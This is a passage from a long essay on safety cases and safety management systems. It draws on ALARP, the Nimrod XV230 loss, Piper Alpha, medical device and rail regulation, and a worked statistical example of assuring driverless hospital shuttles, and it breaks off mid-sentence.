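Between the upper and lower figures a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. The usual authority is a 1949 case about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which the Court of Appeal compared the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it. The mine's owner could refuse a precaution only if there was a gross disproportion between the two. In symbols, a duty holder must adopt a measure unless

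$C > D \times B$

where $C$ is the cost of the measure, $B$ is the value of the harm it would prevent, and $D$ is the disproportion factor, which is greater than 1.

Suppose a pool has 2,000 regular swimmers and expects one drowning in 50 years. Each swimmer's risk is then 1 in 100,000 per year, which lies between the two limits for the public. Underwater cameras that alert the lifeguards would halve that risk, preventing one death per century on average. If the council values preventing a death at £2 million, the cameras are worth £20,000 a year. They cost £30,000 a year, so the council would not buy them on a plain comparison of cost and benefit. If the benefit is multiplied by a factor of 3, the council must buy them unless they cost more than £60,000 a year.

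No statute fixes the factor. In evidence to the public inquiry on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the HSE suggested up to 3 for workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. Most duty holders never do the calculation, because inspectors generally accept established good practice as enough for an ordinary hazard. The calculation matters most for a novel system, or when a duty holder proposes to do less than others do.

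The word "gross" has been criticised. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes a 2011 judgment in which a member of the UK's highest court called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the government had asked to review nuclear regulation, recommended new secondary legislation requiring duty holders to do what is proportionate, "taking into account a multi-faceted consideration of the level of risk". The government accepted the Taskforce's recommendations in principle in the Budget two days later. The change would apply well beyond nuclear sites, since the law on workplace safety is general. Nail writes as an advocate of the change, because his firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed substantively the same test to the Taskforce.

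The proposal would remove the standing presumption in favour of the cameras, but it doesn't simply set $D$ to 1, since a high risk could still justify spending more than the calculated benefit. Supporters can say that money spent on tiny reductions in risk can't go to larger ones. But the people who pay for a precaution are often not the people who would die without it, and the estimate of benefit may be too low. A factor above 1 gives some protection against both problems.

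### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, was flying over Helmand in Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, reports that the crew had two warnings within 90 seconds of finishing mid-air refuelling, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist further back. Within a minute the aircraft lost cabin pressure, and within two minutes a camera operator reported flames behind the engines on the right-hand side. The pilots turned for Kandahar. Six minutes after the first warning, the pilot of another aircraft saw XV230 explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died.

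The fire had started in a compartment the crew could not reach. Fuel had most probably overflowed from a tank during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in again near a duct carrying very hot air. Engineers had fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 to supply extra air conditioning, and made mid-air refuelling permanent in about 1989. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that the overflow valve and the duct both worked as designed. An inspection for broken parts would therefore have found nothing. To find the hazard, someone had to consider the combined effect of the three changes.

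The Ministry of Defence had paid people to ask that kind of question. Since September 2002 its regulations had required a safety case for each type of military aircraft. BAE Systems, which had inherited the Nimrod from its original maker, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to Haddon-Cave's report, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

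In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which followed a two-year inquiry, Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. According to the Review, 40 percent of the hazards were "Open" and 30 percent were "Unclassified" when BAE Systems handed over its work. Hazard H73, the entry for a fire caused by the duct, was both Open and Unclassified. In Haddon-Cave's account, BAE Systems deliberately hid the scale of the unfinished work from its customer and gave the impression that the task was complete. QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The project team then had to grade the remaining hazards, and it graded H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader told the inquest that the explosion had been graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher, which would have led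 to further action.

A low grade needs facts to support it, and several of the facts were wrong. The Military Aviation Authority gives these examples.

| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system for detecting and suppressing fire protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
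| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and operational aircraft had about one a fortnight by 2006 |

People who flew or serviced the Nimrod could have corrected most of the errors in its safety case in an afternoon. But none of the crews or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, helped write the case, and very few knew it existed. The full version could be read at only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. Everyone involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had been flying for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork about something they already knew.

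Haddon-Cave also criticised the coroner for recommending that the fleet be grounded until certain repairs were complete. He thought the coroner had misunderstood ALARP, which does not require a duty holder to remove every risk before continuing to operate.

### "Risk Cases" and the Ministry's answer

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change what people thought they were for. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that people would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety, and defined a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". Each aircraft type would have one concise case for its whole life, backed by a single risk register. The armed services and their regulator would write the case instead of buying it from industry, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

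He supported this with a long list of complaints. Consultants who had never seen an aircraft produced huge files about it, partly to justify their invoices. Trivial hazards got as much space as catastrophic ones. Cases for old aircraft described the original design and left out decades of wear. Auditors checked that people had followed the right process but seldom asked whether the case was any good.

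The Defence Secretary apologised to Parliament on the day of publication, and the Ministry accepted most of the recommendations, but not the new name. The UK government's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* records that people knew the term "safety case" well and a change would cause confusion. The Ministry accepted the one-line definition for aircraft. Haddon-Cave had wanted the regulator to own the case, but the Ministry gave ownership to the duty holders who operate the aircraft, and it continued to rely on manufacturers for the first version. It also created the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which required a common risk register and a common four-by-four grid for risks to life.

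Auditors who checked on progress in 2012 found the new rules in place but did not examine in detail whether the cases had become shorter. They also found that the role of front-line staff was still developing, and that it could be unclear who owned a case at each stage.

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) later found that many safety cases still collected evidence without connecting it to a claim. A study it commissioned recommended an "argument-based" approach in 2016. The MAA's manual now defines a safety case as a structured argument. The definition is much like Adelard's and close to the wording in use before the accident, which Haddon-Cave had wanted to replace. Under the MAA's *Regulatory Article 1205*, the report on a case should set out claims, arguments and evidence, and the measures it describes should still support a judgement that risks are ALARP and tolerable.

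### Was the failed case a risk case already?

Nimrod can also be evidence against Haddon-Cave's remedy. The safety case that failed was largely a list of numbered hazards, each with a grade and a status. Hazard H73, for example, had a severity, a likelihood and eventually a verdict. If this list was already a form of risk management, renaming the case would not have saved the aircraft.

A defender can reply that nobody had carried out the process. A log in which 40 percent of the hazards are open is unfinished, as anyone who read it could see, but the people who signed it off had not read it. This is a good answer for the handover in 2004 but a weaker one for the final verdict, because by then the project team had assessed H73 and closed the question. The entry had gone through the whole process and was still wrong, and a reader who saw "Tolerable" had no particular reason to ask about the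 fire suppression system.

An argument diagram might not have improved the Nimrod safety case, because its author could have used the same false statement about fire suppression to support the claims. Kelly has warned of a related problem, in which the writer claims that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cites the hazard log as evidence, so the argument adds nothing to the log. The Nimrod case most needed somebody to check the document against an actual aircraft, and neither an argument diagram nor a record of risk management guarantees that anyone will do that.

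Some people who write arguments have since adopted Haddon-Cave's aim. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Richard Hawkins, who helped devise the separate confidence argument, wants people who build cases to focus on risk and look for ways the system may be unsafe. He expects a better process for building cases to help more than new notations.

### Medical devices and the NHS

Health care uses both assurance cases and *risk management files*, sometimes for the same product. Under ISO 14971, a device's manufacturer keeps a risk management file that contains or points to the plan, the analysis of each hazard, the tests of each control and the judgement on overall residual risk. For most devices, regulators find the safety reasoning in this file, and there is no separate assurance case.

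The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made an exception for infusion pumps by recommending, in draft guidance in 2010 and final guidance in 2014, that manufacturers submit a safety assurance case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA had received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps, and manufacturers had made 87 recalls. Many of the problems came from faulty software or confusing controls, which were risks that manufacturers were supposed to have managed.

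The risk management file for the morphine pump would list the typing error, the software's dose limit, a test of that limit and a low residual risk. The assurance case would claim that the pump prevents a dangerous dose when a nurse mistypes the rate. To support that claim, its author has to show that the software enforces the limit, that the limit is right for morphine, and that the hospital has loaded the right limits into the pump. The test in the file covers only the first of these. A careful team could also have listed a wrong limit and a loading error as causes in the file, but omitting either from the assurance case would leave a visible gap in the argument.

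Two mandatory National Health Service (NHS) standards cover health software in England. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other bodies that put the software into use. Each organisation keeps a hazard log, writes a clinical safety case report, and appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The standards describe the report as an argument, a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe in its setting, but most of its material comes from the hazard log, which records the hazards, their scores for severity and likelihood, the controls, and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

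Because there are two reports, the second organisation has to continue the reasoning of the first. For example, a manufacturer may control a hazard by telling users to check a result, and the hospital then has to judge whether its staff will do so on its wards.

The same arrangements apply to AI products. In April 2025 NHS England published guidance on ambient scribes, AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. NHS England expects suppliers to comply with DCB0129 and organisations that use the tools to comply with DCB0160. A typical hazard is a note that leaves out a patient's allergy, and the usual control is that the clinician reads the draft before saving it. The residual risk therefore depends on how carefully clinicians read each draft, even after checking many others that day.

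ISO 14971 still sets out the risk management process for AI that counts as a medical device. British and American standards bodies have published a companion, BS/AAMI 34971, on hazards particular to machine learning, such as biased data and users who trust the output too much. The FDA asked developers for a risk management file in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, but it still recommends assurance cases only for infusion pumps.

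### What a closed hazard settles

A properly prepared record of risk management shows which hazards the organisation found, how it judged them against a criterion declared in advance, what it decided to do about each, and who accepted the remaining risk. A regulator can use it to challenge a particular decision, and a manager with a limited budget can see where to spend next. An argument that concludes "the system is safe" is less useful for either purpose.

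The record omits any hazard that nobody found. It also handles combinations poorly, because each row covers only one hazard. The fire on XV230 needed an overflow valve, a hot duct and a gap in the fuselage, and three separate design changes over twenty years had created the danger. Teams can consider such combinations when they evaluate the overall residual risk, but they will miss them if they only add up the rows.

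The log also cannot show that its controls will last. The pool manager's name is now beside the morning check, but how the council runs its pools determines whether she has enough staff to do it in August and whether the council will support her if she closes the pool on a busy Saturday.

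## The case as part of a safety management system

People who treat the safety case as part of a safety management system think regulators should care most about how the organisation behaves. For example, inspecting a pool's drain can't show whether the council will support a manager who closes the pool on a busy Saturday. In their view, most dangerous operations begin with reasonable controls, which then decay. Trained staff leave, repairs are put off, and a short cut becomes normal because nothing bad happened the first fifty times. An argument that was sound on opening day may no longer describe the pool. The regulator should therefore ask whether the duty holder can keep risk under control year after year, including risks that nobody has thought of yet.

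Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, gave some good evidence for this view in a 2018 speech to the offshore industry. He described accidents that had followed clear warnings. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed with its vehicle doors open in 1987 and sank. Other ships in the fleet had already sailed with open doors, and captains had asked for indicator lights, but head office managers derided the requests. After the sinking, the company fitted the lights to its remaining ships in a few days. In the same year, a fire started in a wooden escalator at King's Cross Underground station. People had proposed replacing wood with metal after earlier fires, but nobody at London Underground took responsibility for seeing the proposals through.

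Before both accidents, people had identified the danger and a remedy, so a better analysis of the ferry or the escalator would have added little. But Cullen chose his examples to make this point, and they do not show how many organisations ignored similar warnings and had no accident.

### The four components of an SMS

The best-known description of a safety management system (SMS) comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel. Its scheme covers airlines, airports, air traffic services, repair firms and aircraft manufacturers. The scheme has four components, which the table applies to the swimming pool.

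| Component | What the organisation needs | What an auditor might look for at the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy and objectives | Commitment from senior managers, named people who answer for safety, emergency plans, a written description of the SMS | Whether the pool manager has written authority to close the pool, and whether she has ever used it |
| Safety risk management | A way to find hazards, assess the risks and control them | Whether staff reassessed the risks when the council added a slide |
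| Safety assurance | Monitoring of safety performance, control of changes, continuous improvement of the SMS | Whether anyone compares the log of morning checks with the actual state of the covers |
| Safety promotion | Training, and communication about safety | Whether a lifeguard who started last week knows about last month's near miss |

The whole ISO 14971 process, from hazard to residual risk, fits inside the second row. "Assurance" has a narrower meaning here than in "assurance case". It means checking that the controls, and the SMS itself, work in practice. An organisation has to do this by watching for smaller signs, such as overdue repairs and missed drills, because, as Conlin and colleagues point out, catastrophes are so rare that their absence proves little.

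The components are only useful if they work together. Suppose a lifeguard finds a loose drain cover. She reports it because she was trained to, and because nobody scolded the last person who reported a fault. The manager closes the pool, as the council's policy allows. An engineer finds that the pool's chemicals have corroded the screws, so the team updates the entry in the hazard log and orders better screws. Three months later, somebody checks whether the new screws have held and whether the council's other pools have the same problem. If any of these people fails to act, the cover may come loose again.

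Aviation regulators often grade each part of an SMS by asking whether it is present, suitable, operating and effective. The pool's incident book is present if it exists, and suitable if it has room for near misses as well as injuries. It is operating if staff write in it, and effective if their entries make the pool safer. An auditor can confirm in a minute that the book exists, but may need months of entries to judge whether it is effective.

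### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

Occidental Petroleum operated Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea about 110 miles from Aberdeen. On the night of 6 July 1988 a pump failed and the crew tried to start the spare. They did not know that a maintenance team had removed a relief valve from the spare pump's pipework and loosely fitted a blank plate in its place. Flammable vapour escaped and exploded. The fire spread to gas pipelines that connected the platform to others, and 167 people died, including two rescuers.

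The platform had a permit-to-work system that should have warned the crew. Under such a system, maintenance staff need a signed form before they work on equipment, and operators check the forms before they restart it. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a condensed version of Cullen's report, describes how the system failed. The pump and the valve had separate permits with no cross-references, and staff had probably filed them in different places. A supervisor suspended the valve permit at the end of his shift without telling the operations staff, and nobody mentioned the valve at the handover.

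These were long-standing habits. Staff often left signatures and gas test results off permits, and operators often closed permits without inspecting the job. The company required weekly evacuation drills but held only 13 in one six-month period. In May 1988, tests showed that about half the sprinkler heads in one of the worst-hit areas of the platform were blocked, a problem the company had known about since 1984. The crew also switched the fire pumps to manual control whenever divers were in the water, although a 1983 fire protection audit had recommended ending the practice. On the night of the explosion, nobody could reach the pumps to start them.

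Managers did not know how bad things were because they did not look. The platform's lead safety operator monitored the permits and reported no problems, which managers took to mean that all was well. Nine months before the disaster, a rigger had died in an accident that involved both the permit system and a poor handover. Occidental pleaded guilty but did not substantively improve the permit system.

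The platform itself also had weaknesses that decay does not explain. Its structural steel had no fireproofing, and there were no valves on the seabed to cut off the gas. A good argument about the platform should have exposed both weaknesses. But Occidental already had the analysis it needed. Consultants had warned the company in 1986 that a prolonged gas fire would be almost impossible to fight, but its managers did not believe that such a fire would happen and failed to act on the analysis.

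Cullen had expected to investigate equipment. Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury* quotes him as saying in 2013 that he soon found that safety management was "fundamental, and running through everything". Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults, but in Cullen's view the inspection system gave too little attention to how Occidental managed safety.

Hansard (1990) records the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presenting Cullen's 106 recommendations to Parliament. Operators would submit a safety case covering the adequacy of their safety management system (SMS), the control of major hazards, and the arrangements for refuge and escape. Cullen wanted the account of the SMS to include its safety objectives, the means of achieving them, the performance standards, and how the company would monitor adherence to those standards. The operator would regularly audit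 its own SMS, and the regulator would review and audit that work.

The regulator would mostly check how well the company checked itself. This was practical because each company had people on its platforms every day, while the regulator had few inspectors. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, put the number of full-time field inspectors at eight, for 217 installations. Even several times as many could not have watched every permit. The weakness is that the regulator then depends on the company's candour. Internal checks can also fail, as they did at Occidental, which had somebody monitoring its permits.

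### What an offshore case must demonstrate

According to the HSE, the first regulations based on the report took effect on 31 May 1993. Under regulation 16 of their current successor, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), the duty holder must put enough detail in its case to demonstrate that:

- its management system is adequate to ensure that it complies with safety law and manages its contractors satisfactorily;
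- it has adequate arrangements for audits and audit reports;
- it has identified all hazards that could cause a major accident;
- it has evaluated the risks of major accidents, and has taken or will take suitable measures to control them;
- for an installation that does not produce oil or gas, such as a drilling rig, it has identified the major hazards of every operation the installation can perform.

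The items about management and audits come before any mention of hazards, and none of the five is a claim that the installation is safe. The law still covers the installation itself, because the case must also contain other details specific to it, and an independent verifier examines the equipment on which safety depends under a separate scheme.

Several other duties connect the case to daily work. The operator of a production platform must submit the case at least six months before starting up, unless the authority allows less time, and may not start until the authority accepts it. The operator must then review the case thoroughly at least every five years and ensure that people follow any procedures in it that may affect health, safety or the environment. Failing to do so is an offence, although the operator has a defence if following the procedure would have been unsafe and there was no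 time to revise the case. The authority can demand revisions and, if it does not accept them, suspend the case, which stops the installation from operating. The 2015 regulations also require a written policy that covers directors' continuous responsibility for ensuring that the company's arrangements to prevent major accidents work as intended.

*Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes Cullen's first recommendation, which was that an operator should prepare a case "in respect of each of its installations". An operator with six platforms therefore writes six cases that describe the same company. It has to explain how head office's arrangements work on each platform, but it can also easily copy text from one case to the next.

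Early acceptances often depended on what companies would do afterwards. By the end of November 1995 the HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations and refused none, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. It accepted many of them only after operators committed to major improvements. The regulator may have been lenient, or it may have negotiated until each case was good enough. Either way, accepting a promise is reasonable only if the company can be trusted to keep it and the regulator can find out whether it has.

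### The case inside the SMS: SMP12

An offshore safety case has to demonstrate the safety management system (SMS), whereas the Ministry of Defence treats the case as one of several procedures within the SMS. Teams that buy military equipment follow numbered safety management procedures (SMPs). SMP12, in the Ministry's online safety and environmental management system for acquisition (ASEMS), covers the safety case. Under ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the case brings together the results of the earlier procedures, SMP01 to SMP09, which include a preliminary hazard analysis.

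Work on the case begins while the equipment is still a concept. The team then produces a report at several decision points: when it seeks approval for the full business case, and before system acceptance, user trials, production and entry into service. Before user trials, the team has to show that the risks to the people involved are under control, even though their training may be incomplete. Before entry into service, it has to confirm that training courses, facilities and logistic support are ready.

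This arrangement exists partly because military staff change posts often and large organisations lose track of past decisions. It lets a new project manager read why a predecessor accepted a risk. ASEMS describes the case as the basis for managing safety as well as a means of demonstrating it, which is close to the use that Conlin and colleagues rejected.

The procedure also covers projects that go ahead before the evidence is complete. Suppose the Ministry wants to put the patrol boat into service before anyone has tested it in rough water. The responsible official can attach a caveat that limits the boat to calm conditions. According to ASEMS, the official should consider how the people who need to know will hear of the limit, who will enforce it, whether it creates new hazards, and whether it could interact badly with other limits. An argument about the boat could state "calm water only"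 as context, while these questions concern whether a crew called out to a rescue in a gale will know about the limit and obey it.

The arrangement is somewhat circular. The case must include evidence that the project team has implemented its SMS as defined and that people in key roles were competent, so the team uses one part of its SMS to report on the rest. ASEMS allows for independent review of the documents "where necessary". A team that has been careless about its procedures may be just as careless in reporting on them, so the evidence is much stronger if somebody outside the team has checked it.

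### Certificates instead of cases on the railways

In 2006, Britain dropped the legal requirement for railways to have a safety case. The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations instead required main-line train companies to hold a safety certificate, and the companies that manage track and signalling to hold a safety authorisation. To get either, a company has to satisfy the rail regulator that it has an adequate safety management system (SMS). A certificate lasts up to five years, during which inspectors check how the SMS works in practice.

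The main reason for the change was a 2004 European directive that aimed to open up the railway market. A train company could not easily enter another country if each country had its own way of approving safety, so the directive set common requirements for an SMS. One part of the certificate recorded acceptance of the company's SMS and was valid across the European Union. Another part covered the requirements of a particular national network. The British government also took the opportunity to replace three sets of regulations with one.

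Companies still had to assess their risks and reduce them as far as was reasonably practicable, but the law no longer required a single document explaining why all the arrangements together made the railway safe. If most railway cases merely described an SMS, as Conlin and colleagues complained, the railways may not have lost much. But a company with a good case lost something, because an SMS can meet every common requirement and still be poorly suited to the company's own routes and trains.

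After the railways adopted certificates based on an SMS, they still needed another way to examine particular products, because an operator's certificate could not show that a new type of train was safe. The 2006 regulations dealt with this through "safety verification", in which an independent and competent person examined new or altered trains and infrastructure that would bring significant new risks.

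### Continuing operations and single changes

Zotov (2021) wrote in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* that aviation regulators did not yet widely require safety cases, although some operators had chosen to use them. Air traffic control has more experience with them than most of the industry, and European practice distinguishes two kinds of safety case.

A *unit safety case* covers a continuing operation, such as the control tower at one airport. It has to show that the daily service is safe and will remain so for a stated period. The evidence includes staffing, training, the condition of equipment, traffic levels and past incidents. The unit has to update the case as these change.

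A *project safety case* covers one change. Suppose the tower replaces the paper strips controllers use to track flights with an electronic display. The project team looks only at the risks that the display creates or alters, such as a frozen screen or a controller selecting the wrong aircraft, and at the risks of the changeover, because aircraft will still be arriving while the staff switch systems. The project safety case can assume that the tower is already safe, or rely on the unit safety case to show this.

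After the changeover, the unit should add the results to its own case. Otherwise, the next project team will rely on a description of the tower as still using paper. A series of project cases can also miss a danger that builds up across several changes, as one did on the Nimrod. With a unit safety case, somebody is responsible for considering the whole operation, but this helps only if that person compares the document with how the unit currently works.

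### How the assessor's work changes

An assessor can review much of a finished argument at a desk, but has to visit the company, usually more than once, to assess an SMS. According to a summary in Hansard (1991), Cullen wanted the regulator to probe the company's assessments and controls, audit its monitoring and test the actual results.

An auditor examining the permit system on Piper Alpha in this way might have started with the written procedure, then checked twenty recent permits for missing signatures and gas tests. He would have listened to a shift handover and asked operators, away from their managers, whether they always inspected a job before closing the permit and what they did when short of time. According to the case history, some staff already knew that handovers were poor, and one senior technician had raised concerns about the permits at a company meeting earlier that year.

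If one permit in twenty is defective, an auditor who checks twenty at random still has about a 36 percent chance of finding no defects. On Piper Alpha the faults were common enough that even a small sample would probably have revealed them. A rare but deadly lapse is much harder to find by sampling, which is one reason to interview people as well as read forms.

Records of *corrective action* are often the most informative evidence. The auditor picks an old finding and checks who received it, what they decided to do and by what date, whether they did it, and whether anyone confirmed that it worked. The 1983 recommendation about the fire pumps would have failed this test for five years. Under the 2015 regulations, an offshore duty holder must keep a written statement of each audit's main findings and recommendations, the action it proposes and the timetable. It must also record what it then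 did. Copies must stay on the installation for three years. The auditors may work for the duty holder if they are independent enough of the management system to judge it objectively.

Inspectors still look at equipment. The HSE's offshore guide on leaks of dangerous substances lists small tubing and flexible hoses among the topics for inspection, along with monitoring arrangements and safety culture. If a hose leaks, an inspector may ask why the company's own checks missed it.

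Assessors of organisations also need to hear from people at different levels, because a policy may be clear to the board but unknown to the people who are supposed to follow it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA's) *Cranfield Safety Assurance Review* examined how the CAA handles safety assurance. It drew on confidential conversations with people from the board chair to field staff, observation of seven internal review meetings and a study of documents.

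It is less clear when an assessor has seen enough evidence. European law has required operators of major chemical sites to have an SMS since the 1990s, but a European Commission Joint Research Centre document reports widespread questions about when inspectors can conclude that an operator has taken adequate steps. An argument has a finite number of claims to check, whereas an assessor examining an SMS can always interview another shift, and the answers may be different the next year.

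### What a sound SMS leaves open

A company that passes this kind of assessment has given good reason to believe that it will notice and respond when controls weaken. That matters most for dangers that nobody could have included in the original case, such as a new contractor, a change of owner or a fault that appears after ten years. Unlike an argument about a single drain, the finding also covers everything the company runs under the same SMS.

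The finding is much weaker evidence about any particular product. Kelly notes that people typically regard arguments from how a system was developed and managed as weaker than arguments from the system itself, though the two can work well together. An audit might show that the council has a procedure for choosing and testing drains, that competent staff followed it, and that managers act on complaints. It would not show how hard this drain pulls on a swimmer, unless the auditor also looked at the engineer's test and checked whether it was the right test. For similar reasons, European rules require the makers of self-driving vehicles to have an SMS and still provide for tests of the vehicle. Even if there were strong evidence that organisations with good SMSs have fewer accidents, the drain in this pool could still be one of the exceptions.

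## One driverless shuttle, assured in three ways

The three forms are easier to compare on a single system. Suppose a hospital runs ten driverless shuttles between its car parks and its wards. The hospital is the duty holder. The example and its figures are invented, except for figures credited to a named source. Together the shuttles drive 500,000 km a year, or about 1,370 km a day, on a 4 km loop road that they share with pedestrians, ambulances and delivery vans. The developer releases new software every month. Before the service opened, the developer drove the shuttles 200,000 km round the loop, with a safety driver in each one, without injuring anyone.

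### An argument about version 4.2

The top claim has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be false. The hospital claims that the shuttles, running software version 4.2 on the campus loop at no more than 20 km/h, injure people no more often than average traffic on British urban roads. The version, route and speed limit define the operating context. The hospital chose average traffic as its standard for what is safe enough, and a patients' group might reply that people on crutches deserve a stricter one.

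Drawn as a diagram, the argument would have a branch for each kind of dangerous encounter. One branch concerns a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked ambulance. When a shuttle detects a parked vehicle that hides the roadside, it slows to 10 km/h. The distance it then needs to stop is

$d = vt + v^2/2a$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ is the delay before the brakes act and $a$ is the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the shuttle stops in 2.4 metres from 10 km/h. From 20 km/h it would need 6.6 metres.

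The claim in this branch is that a shuttle will stop short of anyone who walks out at least 3 metres ahead of it. (A person who steps out 1 metre ahead needs a separate claim, perhaps about how wide a gap the shuttle leaves when it passes.) The evidence is 300 test-track trials in which engineers pulled a dummy out from behind a real ambulance when the shuttle was 3 metres away. The shuttle stopped in time in every trial. The warrant is that a shuttle that stops for this dummy on this track will also stop for people on the loop, because its sensors detect the dummy and people equally well and its brakes work equally well on both surfaces.

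A reviewer looking for defeaters would start with the warrant. The engineers ran the trials on a dry track. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the shuttle needs 3.3 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian. The developer can answer this defeater by making the shuttles slow to 8 km/h in rain, which brings the distance back to 2.4 metres. The trials also used a dummy of a standing adult. A hospital patient in a wheelchair is lower and has a different outline, and the trials don't show that the shuttle would detect one in time. The developer has to run more trials or narrow the claim, and a claim that excludes wheelchair users would be worthless at a hospital. A third defeater is that a shuttle may not recognise an ambulance with its rear doors open as a parked vehicle. It would then arrive at 20 km/h and need more than twice the available 3 metres to stop.

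Each answer improves the branch, but the case also needs branches for cyclists, reversing vans and children, and an argument that the list of branches is complete.

### What 200,000 km can show

The test record covers only 200,000 km, which is too short a distance to replace this work. It does include every kind of encounter that happened on the loop, even kinds that nobody thought to list.

Suppose the shuttles injure people at a constant rate of $r$ per kilometre, and each kilometre is independent of the others. The probability of driving $n$ kilometres without an injury is then $e^{-rn}$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

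$e^{-rn} = 0.05$, so $r = \ln 20 / n \approx 3/n$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For the shuttles, 3 divided by 200,000 km gives 1.5 injuries per 100,000 km, with 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were any higher, the developer would have had less than a 5 percent chance of finishing the tests without an injury. Over 500,000 km a year, 1.5 per 100,000 km comes to 7.5 injuries. The test record is therefore compatible with a service that injures somebody every seven weeks. (The rule applies to the track trials too. After 300 successes, the shuttle could still fail about once in every 100 attempts.)

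The hospital has promised much better than that. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) gives a rate of 675 casualties per billion vehicle miles on urban roads in 2024, or about 0.04 per 100,000 km. At that rate the fleet would injure one person about every five years. The upper bound from the tests is about 36 times the benchmark. To bring it down to the benchmark, the hospital would need about 7 million km, or 14 years of service, without an injury.

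The tests also can't show whether the shuttle is safer than ordinary traffic, which would get through 200,000 km without a casualty about 92 percent of the time. That benchmark is itself inexact. The Department for Transport says that the police never learn of many non-fatal casualties, and a hospital loop at 20 km/h is not a typical urban road.

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so the distances needed are much longer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to American roads, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, and it would take the ten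 shuttles nearly 900 years.

That is the easier case, because it assumes that no one dies during the test. If the cars kill people at the same rate as human drivers and the developer wants to measure that rate to within 20 percent, it has to observe about 96 deaths, which means driving 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe with respect to deaths, although a few million failure-free miles could be enough for crashes and injuries.

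Waymo's driverless taxis have since covered about the distance in the first calculation. The company's figures for its five listed areas add up to about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 3 crashes against a benchmark of 58. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, though Waymo chose the benchmark and made the comparison itself. The hospital can't rely on these results, because its shuttles are different vehicles on a different road.

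One reply to Kalra and Paddock is that engineers have already analysed and tested the vehicle before a road test begins, so the miles only have to add to the confidence they start with. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how many miles that takes, using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states how confident they were before the road test, and the method makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that statement. In the paper's example, this reduces the failure-free miles required from 275 million to 69 million. But if 43 people die during the test, the same starting beliefs lead the method to require 10 to 20 times as many miles as other methods do.

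A simplified version for the shuttles shows how much the result depends on the assessor's initial belief. Suppose the injury rate must be either the benchmark of 0.04 per 100,000 km or a bad rate of 1.5. After the same 200,000 km of tests, an assessor who initially thought the two rates equally likely should be about 95 percent confident in the benchmark rate, while one who gave it only a 10 percent chance should be about 67 percent confident. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* is a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list by an author of one reply to the RAND report. It says that strong claims remain hard to prove even with this kind of reasoning, and that people still claim great safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

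So the assessor needs the branch about the ambulance, and all the others, alongside the test record, because those branches give a reason to start with some confidence.

The record is also weaker than the arithmetic suggests, for three reasons:

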